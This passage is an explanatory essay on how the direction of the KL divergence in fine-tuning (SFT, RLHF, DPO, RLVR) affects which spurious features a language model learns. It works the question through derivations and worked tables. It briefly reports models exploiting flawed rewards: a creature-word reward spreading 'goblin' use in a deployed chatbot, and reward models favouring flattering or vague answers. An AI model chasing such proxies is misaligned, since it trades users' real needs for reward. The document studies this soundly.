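# How the choice of divergence in fine-tuning affects which spurious features a language model learns

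## Fine-tuning, divergences and spurious features

Fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems. Developers train the model on example responses, or on scores and comparisons of model-written responses. Either way, the model can learn whatever the good responses have in common, including features that do not matter. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about short passages, and nine in ten of the good answers in the training set happen to contain a date, while none of the bad ones do. After training, the model may add unnecessary dates to its answers, even though a date has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

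*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) uses this example and builds training sets along the same lines. The added dates are a conjecture, because the experiments measured how often the trained models answered correctly and did not count stray dates. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of this sort in a deployed model. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, and the example responses for training GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins. Rewards and imitation both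 seem to have contributed, so the case illustrates the problem well but does not show how much each contributed.

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property that correlates with good responses in the training data but does not make them good. In the worked examples below, it is always an irrelevant date, called "the marker". Proxy reliance is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on a spurious feature. Showing it requires changing that feature alone. Correlations are not enough because features often occur together. For example, long answers also tend to be more complete.

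Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such a test on preference models, here reward models and AI judges, which score or compare responses. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more list-like. They then had it reverse the change in a second rewrite, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. The preference models favoured the altered version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. A comparable test for a model that writes answers would be to train it with and without the marker in the data and compare the behaviour of the two versions.

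Diversity collapse is a fall in the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt after fine-tuning. It can occur with or without proxy reliance. For example, a model could put a date in every answer but vary its wording and arguments, or it could give the same answer every time, with no date.

### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer collects prompts with responses and adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to each response, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually mask the prompt so that the model learns to predict only the response (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Around ten thousand examples were typical when ChatGPT came out; Lambert now puts a good general-purpose set at about a million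 prompts. SFT uses no bad answers, so in the date example the model would train only on the good ones, nine in ten of which contain the marker.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used human preferences as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3. The usual recipe has three phases, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. The developer first runs SFT. People then compare pairs of answers from the resulting model, and the developer fits a reward model R to their choices, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the last phase the language model writes answers,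 the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushes up the quantity

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training (the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and E_π is an average over its own answers. The reference policy π_ref is the model before reward-based training, normally the SFT model. The last term penalizes π for moving away from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, reward dominates. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and helps to preserve variety.

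Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the same sort of comparisons with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact optimum of J, which the derivation further down gives, and solved it for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward equals β · log(π/π_ref). Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, the awkward term cancels, and an ordinary classification loss remains, for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

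L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ) ]

Each training step in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a related method that also needs no reward model. DPO, KTO and RLHF make up preference-based fine-tuning. DPO fits the scheme below imperfectly because it learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own.

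Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and applied the method after preference-based fine-tuning, with the KL penalty still in place. Researchers often report results on such tasks as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, if one model solves each of two maths problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten samples per problem, the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@k at large k is therefore a rough sign of how much variety a model has kept.

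### The two directions of KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and its value depends on their order. Here p is the target distribution, which would optimise the training objective exactly, and q is the model's distribution. The sums are over all possible responses y.

Forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

Reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

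Both are zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. They differ in whose probabilities weight the average. Suppose that half the answers in the target contain the marker and half do not, while the model includes the marker 99% of the time. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is

0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

and the reverse KL is

0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

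The large term in the forward KL comes from the answers without a date. They make up half of the target, and the model hardly ever produces them. In the reverse KL, the same answers have a weight of 0.01, so their near-absence adds very little to the divergence.

| Target p (marker / no marker) | Model q (marker / no marker) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
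| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.999 / 0.001 | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.637 | 1.614 |

As the model's probability of giving dateless answers approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.693. The last row swaps the two distributions, which also swaps the two KL values. The reverse KL is now large because the model often produces dateless answers, which have almost no probability under the target. This is why the forward KL is usually called mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking.

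### What each kind of training minimises

For SFT the argument is short. Let p_data be the distribution of responses in the training set for a given prompt. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of those responses:

L_SFT(π) = −E_data[log π(y)]

Now write out the forward KL from the data to the model and split the logarithm:

KL(p_data ‖ π) = E_data[log p_data(y)] − E_data[log π(y)]

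The first term is minus the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model. The second term, including its sign, is the SFT loss. So the forward KL equals the SFT loss minus a constant, and any change to the model that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. The target distribution is the data itself, so if 90% of the example answers contain the marker, the exact minimiser of the loss includes it 90% of the time.

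Reward-based training takes a little more work. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising J amounts to minimising a reverse KL, though to a different distribution from the reference policy in the penalty. Their own proof sets β to 1 and absorbs other values into the reward. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a technical blog post, writes the steps out for any β. The first is to expand the penalty, which is itself an average over the model's answers:

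J(π) = E_π[ R(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ]

Since R is the same as β · log exp(R/β), β comes out in front and the reward joins the reference policy inside one logarithm:

J(π) = β · E_π[ log( π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) ) − log π(y) ]

The product π_ref · exp(R/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, repairs that and defines the target:

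π_target(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Putting π_target into the previous line leaves log Z over as a separate term:

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_target) + β log Z

Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on the model being trained, so raising J is equivalent to lowering KL(π ‖ π_target).

A small example confirms the identity. Suppose the reference policy includes the marker in 20% of answers, the reward is 1 with the marker and 0 without it, and β is 0.5. The unnormalised weights are 0.2 · e² = 1.478 and 0.8, so Z is 2.278 and the target includes the marker 65% of the time. A model that always includes the marker gets a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 · log 5 = 0.8047, so J = 1 − 0.8047 = 0.1953. The last formula gives the same value, J = β log Z − 0.5 · log(1/0.6488) = 0.4116 − 0.2163 = 0.1953. Always including the marker therefore gives a lower J than matching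 the target, which gives the maximum of 0.4116.

Korbak and colleagues read the target as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and training is variational inference, the standard way to approximate a posterior with a simpler distribution by minimising a reverse KL. They place the mathematics, which predates its use on language models, within the control-as-inference framework. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for general β and traces it to the same literature. The result depends on the penalty. Without one, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, therefore limits the equivalence to runs that keep the penalty. Several recipes from 2026, including those for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it.

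The two kinds of training minimise opposite directions of KL because the developer has different access to the target in each. In SFT, the developer has samples from the target but no formula for its probabilities. In reward-based training, the developer has the formula, up to the constant Z, but can draw samples only from the model. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* proves that, among f-divergences, forward KL is the only one whose gradient a developer can estimate from target samples alone.

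### The question

A comparison of SFT with reward-based training thus changes both the direction of the divergence and the target distribution, but it is possible to change one without the other. Korbak and colleagues discuss Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL to an explicit target, and describe its results as comparable to those of reinforcement learning with a penalty. A developer can also sample answers from a model, keep the correct ones and run SFT on them. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* explains that this can give SFT the same target as reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, while SFT still minimises the KL divergence in the other direction. The two targets coincide exactly only as β goes to zero.

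When both divergences share a target, they reach zero at the same point, so the direction matters only if the model falls short of that target. In that case, the choice of divergence may affect which spurious features the model learns. No known study varies the divergence alone and then measures proxy reliance, so any conclusion about this effect must rest partly on inference.

One view is that the direction of the divergence determines which spurious features a model learns, with SFT picking up many of those in its data and reward-based training settling on a few. Another is that the reward, the reference policy and the penalty strength determine this, because they define the target distribution. The data and how easily each feature is learned may instead be what matters, whichever divergence the training minimises.

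## The view that the direction of the divergence selects the shortcut

When a model cannot match its target distribution, the direction of the KL divergence affects where the two differ. If only some of the target's answers carry the marker, the direction could determine whether the model produces both kinds of answer or only one. The best support for this view comes from work on approximate inference that predates large language models.

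### Which part of the target a limited model keeps

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, studied how to replace a complicated distribution p with a distribution q from a simpler family, such as the Gaussians. The best replacement depends on how one measures the mismatch. Minka compared a whole range of measures, the α-divergences, which include both directions of KL as limits:

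D_α(p ‖ q) = Σ [ α · p(y) + (1 − α) · q(y) − p(y)^α · q(y)^(1−α) ] / ( α(1 − α) )

As α approaches 1, this becomes the forward KL, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the reverse KL. Replacing α with 1 − α swaps the roles of p and q.

For α ≤ 0, the divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that has none under p. Minka calls these divergences "zero-forcing" because a zero in p forces a zero in q. For α ≥ 1, the divergence is infinite in the opposite case, when q is zero where p is positive, and Minka calls these divergences "inclusive". Values between 0 and 1 blend the two behaviors, so the best q tends to cover several modes (separate regions of high probability) but leave out those far from the main mass.

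A zero-forcing fit often has to leave out part of p. Each outcome with q(y) = 0 adds p(y)/(1 − α) to the divergence. These terms add up over a region, so the best q keeps the region with the most total probability, even if another region has a higher peak. In Minka's illustration, p mixes a tall, narrow Gaussian with a short, wide one, and q has to be a single Gaussian. When α is strongly negative, the best q covers only the wide component, which has more mass.

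For text, the difference between mass and height is large. Suppose one stock reply makes up 5% of a dataset, while a thousand differently worded answers that contain a date make up 0.06% each. The stock reply is by far the most probable single answer, but the dated answers together have 60% of the mass. If the model could cover only one of the two groups, the reverse KL would favour the dated one.

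### A target with content and a marker

Minka's smallest example has two yes-or-no variables that always agree. We can let one stand for content, such as whether an answer includes an explanation, and the other for whether it includes the marker. Three-quarters of the target's answers have both, and a quarter have neither. The model's only limitation is that it must choose the explanation and the marker independently, as if by tossing two weighted coins. It can make the two agree every time only by always including both or always including neither.

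Let a be the model's probability of including an explanation and b its probability of including a date. The forward KL depends on the model only through the average log-probability of the target's answers, and this average splits into a part with a and a part with b:

E_p[log q] = [ ¾ log a + ¼ log(1 − a) ] + [ ¾ log b + ¼ log(1 − b) ]

Each part is highest when the model's probability equals the target rate, so a = b = ¾. Multiplying these probabilities gives the forward-KL column below.

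| Answer | Target | Best fit, forward KL | Best fit, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither explanation nor date | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Explanation only | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| Date only | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| Both | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1 |

Under the forward KL, the marker still appears in 75% of answers, but it no longer reliably matches the content. A quarter of the fitted model's dated answers have no explanation, whereas every dated answer in the target has one. More than a third of all the fitted model's answers are of a kind that the target does not contain.

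Under the reverse KL, any probability on "explanation only" or "date only" makes the divergence infinite, so the only candidates are always including both and never including either. The first has a divergence of log(4/3), about 0.29, and the second has log 4, about 1.39. The best fit therefore puts a date in every answer. Minka's own solution gives this outcome a mass of 3/4 because q need not sum to one there, whereas a language model's probabilities must. The same outcome remains the best fit for every α up to 1/2, so the result does not depend on using exactly the reverse KL.

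It also does not depend on the exact zeros, which a real language model would hardly ever have. Suppose "explanation only" and "date only" each have 1% of the target, "neither" has 24% and "both" has 74%. The forward KL again gives a marker rate of 75%, while the reverse KL gives about 98.5%.

If instead a quarter of the answers have both the marker and an explanation and three-quarters have neither, the forward KL keeps both features at 25% and the reverse KL removes both. Neither direction distinguishes the useful feature from the spurious one, so the two are kept or removed together. Minka makes the related point that, in the original example, both directions would give the correct rate of 75% with the first variable alone. Adding a second variable that carries no new information is enough to move the reverse-KL estimate to 100%.

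### Three predictions

If SFT behaves like the forward-KL fit and reward-based training like the reverse-KL fit, the example suggests three predictions about spurious features.

1. SFT copies a marker at about its frequency in the data.
2. Mode-seeking training makes a majority marker universal and drops a minority one.
3. The difference vanishes if the model can fit the target.

In the earlier example, where nine in ten good answers contain a date, SFT would then produce a date in about 90% of answers, and mode-seeking training on the same target would produce one in every answer.

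The first prediction has support beyond the two-variable case. Minka shows that in an exponential family, where each chosen feature has its own adjustable weight, the forward KL is lowest when the model's average for every feature equals the target's average. If the marker is one of those features, the model matches the target's rate for it even when it gets the marker's connections to other features wrong. A transformer has no dedicated weight for dates in answers, so for a language model the match should be approximate. The general setting is still the same. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the true distribution of text as generally lying outside the family that a model can represent, and maximum-likelihood training as converging to the member of that family closest to it in forward KL.

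In a numerical test relevant to the first two predictions, Minka also fitted a single Gaussian to each of 210 random mixtures of two Gaussians, using different values of α. Minka then compared how much probability each mixture and its fit had above zero. The forward KL gave the smallest average error. The exclusive divergences (those with α below 1) did worse because they tended to put all the mass on one side. If "above zero" stands for "contains the marker", their error is an error in the marker's rate, in the predicted direction.

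In the second prediction, "majority" refers to the largest group of answers, not the most common feature. For example, a target might contain three separate styles of answer: two with dates, each making up 30% of the target, and one without dates, making up 40%. If the model can hold only one style, the reverse KL selects the dateless one, even though 60% of the target's answers contain a date. Minka notes that when the groups are equally large, the fit settles on one of them at random. Two training runs on the same data could then produce models that favor different styles.

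On the third prediction, Minka states in his advice on choosing a divergence that all of the divergences give similar results if the family fits the true distribution well. In the example, a model that could first choose the explanation and then let the date depend on it would reproduce the target exactly under either direction. A later section discusses whether real language models are flexible enough to do this.

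Minka wrote about algorithms for probabilistic networks and did not discuss spurious features, so the step from modes to shortcuts is an inference. Applying the result to fine-tuning assumes that the model cannot represent the whole target and that the groups of answers it must choose between differ in the marker. It also assumes a common target, which SFT and reward-based training normally lack. The predictions concern how often the marker appears, which is different from proxy reliance. For example, the two-coin model puts dates in 75% of its answers, but its choice of content cannot depend on the date.

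### Mode-seeking as an explanation of preference training

The idea entered language-model training partly through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) reasoned, much as Minka had, that a student too small to match its teacher will, under the forward KL, give probability to tokens to which the teacher gives little. The reverse KL can avoid this, but with less varied output. They trained students of 77 million to 800 million parameters on a teacher of about 3 billion. In news summarisation, switching from the forward to the reverse KL made the summaries less varied and often better, though the best divergence differed between tasks.

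Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, used mode-seeking to explain why some methods of preference training outperform others. They looked at on-policy sampling, in which the model trains on answers it has just written, and negative gradients, which explicitly lower the probability of bad answers. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO uses both, DPO uses only the negative gradient, and SFT on the preferred answers uses neither.

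Their simplest experiments used a tiny transformer that wrote ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 100 tokens and received a known reward for each token. In one version, the best tokens were rare under the reference policy, and in the other they were close to its most common ones. On a fixed dataset, training on the best of ten sampled responses worked worse than IPO, a close relative of DPO. Adding a term that lowered the probability of the other nine responses largely closed the gap. Sampling new responses more often also helped, most of all when the best tokens were rare.

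The same pattern appeared when language models were trained to write answers of a given length. When the reward favored the shortest possible answers, which the reference policy seldom wrote, offline DPO reduced the average length to 1.0 and PPO reduced it to 20.5. Reward-weighted regression, an on-policy method that only raises likelihoods, reduced it only to 65.5. When the reward favored the average length in the data, 203, all the methods performed about equally well. With realistic preference data and models of up to 7 billion parameters, DPO also worked better than running SFT on the preferred answers.

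Length is often a spurious feature, but in these experiments it was the real goal. The results therefore show how quickly a method can move a model towards a rare, rewarded feature, but not which of several features the model would adopt.

To unify the results, Tajwar and colleagues classified the methods by divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning with a penalty minimises a reverse KL, as Korbak and colleagues had derived. Offline methods that raise the likelihood of selected or weighted answers minimise a forward KL to the reweighted data. The argument about negative gradients is looser, since DPO does not minimise a reverse KL. Tajwar and colleagues proved that, for suitably chosen pairs, a negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers at least as much as training without one. The proof does not show which of several good answers gains the most.

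The classification has nonetheless become a common starting point. Lambert teaches it, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SFT and reinforcement learning in these terms before turning to a different question, how each changes a model's internal activations.

### Differences during training

Tajwar and colleagues also added something that Minka's analysis lacks. Minka compared the best fits, where training would end. They compared single steps of training, for a model that chooses from a list of options and has a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each. Such a model can match any target, so by the third prediction the direction should not matter. With p as the target, q as the current model and η as the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the score of option y by

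Forward KL: η · [ p(y) − q(y) ]

Reverse KL: η · q(y) · [ log( p(y)/q(y) ) + KL(q ‖ p) ]

The forward step depends on how far the model's probability is from the target's. In the reverse step, the model's current probability q(y) multiplies everything else, so the probabilities of options the model already uses move faster. With a learning rate of 1, the table applies the formulas to a target in which good answers with and without a date are equally common, and a model that starts out writing far more of the dated ones.

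| Answer | Target | Current model | Forward step | Reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with date | 0.45 | 0.20 | +0.250 | +0.438 |
| Good, without date | 0.45 | 0.02 | +0.430 | +0.090 |
| Poor | 0.10 | 0.78 | −0.680 | −0.528 |

Before the step, the model writes ten dated good answers for every dateless one. The forward step lowers this ratio to 8.4, towards the target's ratio of 1, while the reverse step raises it to 14.2. Both steps improve the model by making poor answers less likely, but most of the gain from the reverse step goes to dated answers.

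With enough steps, both directions would reach the target and the excess of dates would disappear. But Tajwar and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and that the loss rarely reaches zero, so the third prediction is safe only for training that runs to convergence. The example also suggests that early in training, a marker's spread depends not only on its share of the target, as in Minka's best fit, but also on how often the model already produces it.

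### What later work has found

Later studies have tried to establish which factor causes the behaviour that Tajwar and colleagues called mode-seeking. Several measured forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. A mode-seeking method might seem likely to cause more forgetting, because the model could shift entirely from the old mode to the new one.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the opposite in language models of up to 8 billion parameters, where reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. They then reproduced both patterns in a simulation whose target had an old mode and a new one. When the model was a single Gaussian and learned the new mode to a set level, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL. When the model had two Gaussians, it lost 0.12 under the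 forward KL and kept the old mode largely intact under the reverse KL. The forward KL samples came only from the new mode, so the data may account for part of that loss.

This weakens the second prediction. Minka's result that a minority mode disappears comes from models that can represent only one mode. A language model that already writes both dated and dateless answers may be more like the two-Gaussian model, in which case reverse-KL training could preserve its dateless answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data, since removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs.

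*RL's Razor* (2025) separated the effects of on-policy sampling and negative gradients, which Tajwar and colleagues had grouped together. On science questions, an on-policy method without negative examples behaved much like GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses them. SimPO, an offline method with negative examples, behaved like SFT. At equal accuracy on the new task, the on-policy methods stayed closer to the original model. These results suggest that on-policy sampling, rather than the use of negative gradients, affects how much a model forgets.

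The direction of the KL affects the spread of a model's probabilities more than the sampling does. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the two separately while training a small student on mathematics. The forward KL raised the student's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and the reverse KL lowered it. This held for every teacher and for both sources of text. On-policy sampling raised entropy slightly, but its effect was two to three times smaller than that of the direction. The result supports the view's basic premise that direction alone changes how concentrated a model becomes, but it does not show which features the model concentrates on.

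Negative gradients can also concentrate probability. When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer in a model with softmax outputs, most of that probability moves to whatever is already likely. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it accumulates over long sequences, so that training on pairs of good and bad examples makes the model's distributions more peaked. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the harm arises mainly when the rejected answer is already very improbable. Pushing it down further teaches the model little and can also lower the probability of the preferred answer.

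Tajwar and colleagues had seen signs of this. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, whereas in a 7-billion-parameter model with more distinct pairs, it raised the probability of the preferred ones. Through squeezing, DPO could plausibly lead to shortcuts without any reverse KL. If a model already puts dates in most of its answers, repeated negative updates might make dates even more common, even if no comparison in the data favours a date. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

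The factor q(y) in the reverse-KL step also makes it hard for the model to learn features that it never produces. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), which derives the same gradient for distillation, notes that the gradient vanishes when the student gives a token almost no probability, however strongly the teacher favours that token. The forward-KL gradient does not vanish in this case. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the effect by changing only the direction of the KL in one of its training methods. On recent news that the model had not known before, accuracy reached 38% with the forward KL and 11% with the reverse KL. On a tool-use task where the model started at 34%, accuracy reached 66% and 56% respectively. The other settings came from the main experiments, which used the forward KL, so the reverse KL may have been at some disadvantage. Even so, the gap was much larger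 on the unfamiliar material, as one would expect from the gradients.

A spurious feature can be unfamiliar in the same way, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) comes closest to testing the view on such a feature. The teacher, a 3-billion-parameter model, received a correct demonstration for each science question and an instruction to use only Spanish, a language choice that has no bearing on whether an answer is right. The experiment varied both the direction of the KL and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The student started using Spanish in most settings, including when it trained with the reverse KL on the teacher's text, but not when it trained with the reverse KL on its own text.

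With student-written text, changing the direction of the KL changed whether the student adopted an incidental feature. This is evidence for the view, although the experiment measured how the student wrote, not whether its answers depended on the language. The outcome also differs from the second prediction. The teacher was told to always use Spanish, so a fit that kept the largest mode of the teacher's answers would have been in Spanish throughout, but the student kept its own language. This may be partly because the teacher favours Spanish less strongly when it has to continue a text that the student began in English. The vanishing gradient is also consistent with this result. Reverse-KL training on a model's own answers may mostly amplify markers that the reference policy already produces, and may miss a marker that is common in the target but new to the model.

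## The view that the reward, the reference policy and the penalty strength decide

If training brings a model close to its target, the direction of the KL hardly matters and the model takes on the target's features. In reward-based training, those features depend on the reward, the reference policy and the penalty strength β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this point to explain diversity collapse in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They fitted two kinds of model to a target with several modes. A single Gaussian behaved as Minka's analysis predicts, but a model with a separate adjustable probability for each option matched the whole target with either direction of the KL.

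GX-Chen and colleagues think language models are more like the second kind, so they ask what a model would do if it solved the training problem perfectly. They find that with common settings it would often give almost the same answer every time. They studied variety rather than shortcuts, but the same calculation gives the rate of any feature in the target, including the marker.

### The target under each penalty

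With the usual reverse-KL penalty, the target is the exponential one from the first section, π_ref · exp(R/β) / Z. Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one compares two answers:

log( π_target(y₁) / π_target(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

Suppose first that the reference policy gives both answers the same probability. Their relative probability at the optimum then depends only on the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. If a reward model scores answers 0.1 higher when they contain a date, the exact optimum at this β would have a date in practically every answer.

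When two answers have equal rewards, as any two correct answers do in RLVR, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. In a simulation with 100 options, one of two equally rewarded options was 15 times as likely as the other under the reference policy and remained so after training. Weakening the penalty therefore does not make a good answer that the reference policy seldom gives more likely relative to an equally rewarded answer that it gives often.

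When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely after training. In another simulation, one mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and a better but rarer mode had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained model switched from the first mode to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, even though the direction of the KL stayed the same.

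Some developers use a forward-KL penalty instead, often in the hope of keeping more variety. The objective becomes

J_fwd(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

and its optimum is

π_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum separately. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so this penalty also preserves their ratio from the reference policy. Differences in reward have a milder effect than under the reverse KL because the reward appears in a denominator rather than an exponent.

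One might expect this penalty to make reinforcement learning mass-covering, but it does not make the training a forward-KL minimisation. The penalty amounts to some SFT on the reference policy's answers, while the reward term still averages over the model's own answers. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target could produce the combined gradient. Matching it to the gradient of a forward KL would require a target of the form

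h(y) = β · π_ref(y) + ( R(y) + c ) · π(y)

for some constant c. Unless the reward is the same for every answer, h contains the model's own probabilities and so moves as the model trains.

The type of penalty can still make a difference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one in maths training on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward one kept entropy higher than was useful. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that coverage depends mainly on β and on the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, and not on the type of KL. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), qualifies this by listing the type of penalty among the things that define the target. The preprint also notes that GRPO may have estimated the forward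 KL by accident when its designers meant to use the reverse, so the labels can be misleading.

### An example with four responses

Suppose the reference policy gives only four distinct answers to a question. The marker appears in half of all its samples, but in four fifths of the correct ones.

| Answer | Reference policy |
|---|---|
| Correct, with date | 0.4 |
| Correct, without date | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with date | 0.1 |
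| Wrong, without date | 0.4 |

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so dates add nothing to the reward. The two formulas for the optimum give the following rates.

| β | Correct, reverse-KL penalty | Marker, reverse-KL penalty | Correct, forward-KL penalty | Marker, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 80.9% | 68.5% |
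| 0.1 | >99.9% | 80.0% | 95.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.01 | >99.9% | 80.0% | 99.5% | 79.7% |

As β approaches zero, the share of answers with the marker, a date, rises from 50% to 80% under both penalties, although the reward does not depend on it. Both optima preserve the proportion of dated answers among correct answers and among wrong ones. Under either penalty, the share of dated answers is therefore 20% plus 0.6 times the accuracy. At a given β, the choice of penalty changes this share only by changing the accuracy.

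SFT on the reference policy's correct answers has the same target in this limit, so a model that fits them exactly also puts a date in 80% of its answers. GX-Chen and colleagues name STaR and RAFT as methods of this kind. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that any right-or-wrong reward with a reverse-KL penalty has the same limit, which is the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

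The example also distinguishes this view from the view that the direction of the KL decides. If a limited model had to choose between dated and dateless answers, the reverse KL would favour the dated ones, and the marker rate would be close to 100% instead of 80%.

Now suppose the reward model has a small flaw and adds 0.1 to any answer with a date. Under the reference policy, the odds that a correct answer includes a date are 4 to 1. Fine-tuning with the reverse-KL penalty multiplies these odds by exp(0.1/β).

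| β | Factor on the odds | Odds of a date among correct answers | Share with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | e ≈ 2.72 | 10.9 to 1 | 91.6% |
| 0.01 | e^10 ≈ 22,000 | about 88,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

The reward, the reference policy and the direction of the KL are the same in both rows. With a forward-KL penalty, the factors would be about 3.2 and 26, so a flawed reward is one case where the type of penalty matters a good deal. SFT on samples filtered only for correctness would leave the share at 80%, since the bonus wouldn't affect which samples the developer keeps. But if the developer kept only the answers with the highest reward, every training example would contain a date.

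How strongly a penalty constrains training also depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that a target with 90% correct answers requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Two experiments with the same β but different starting models can therefore have quite different targets, so the shortcuts their models learn are hard to compare.

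### Correcting the target

If collapse comes from the target, a developer can try to prevent it by changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which makes all good answers equally likely in the target. For each batch of sampled answers, the developer sets a threshold τ for what counts as good. Among the good answers, the one with the highest probability under the reference policy becomes the anchor z. Every good answer y then receives a new reward,

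R(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

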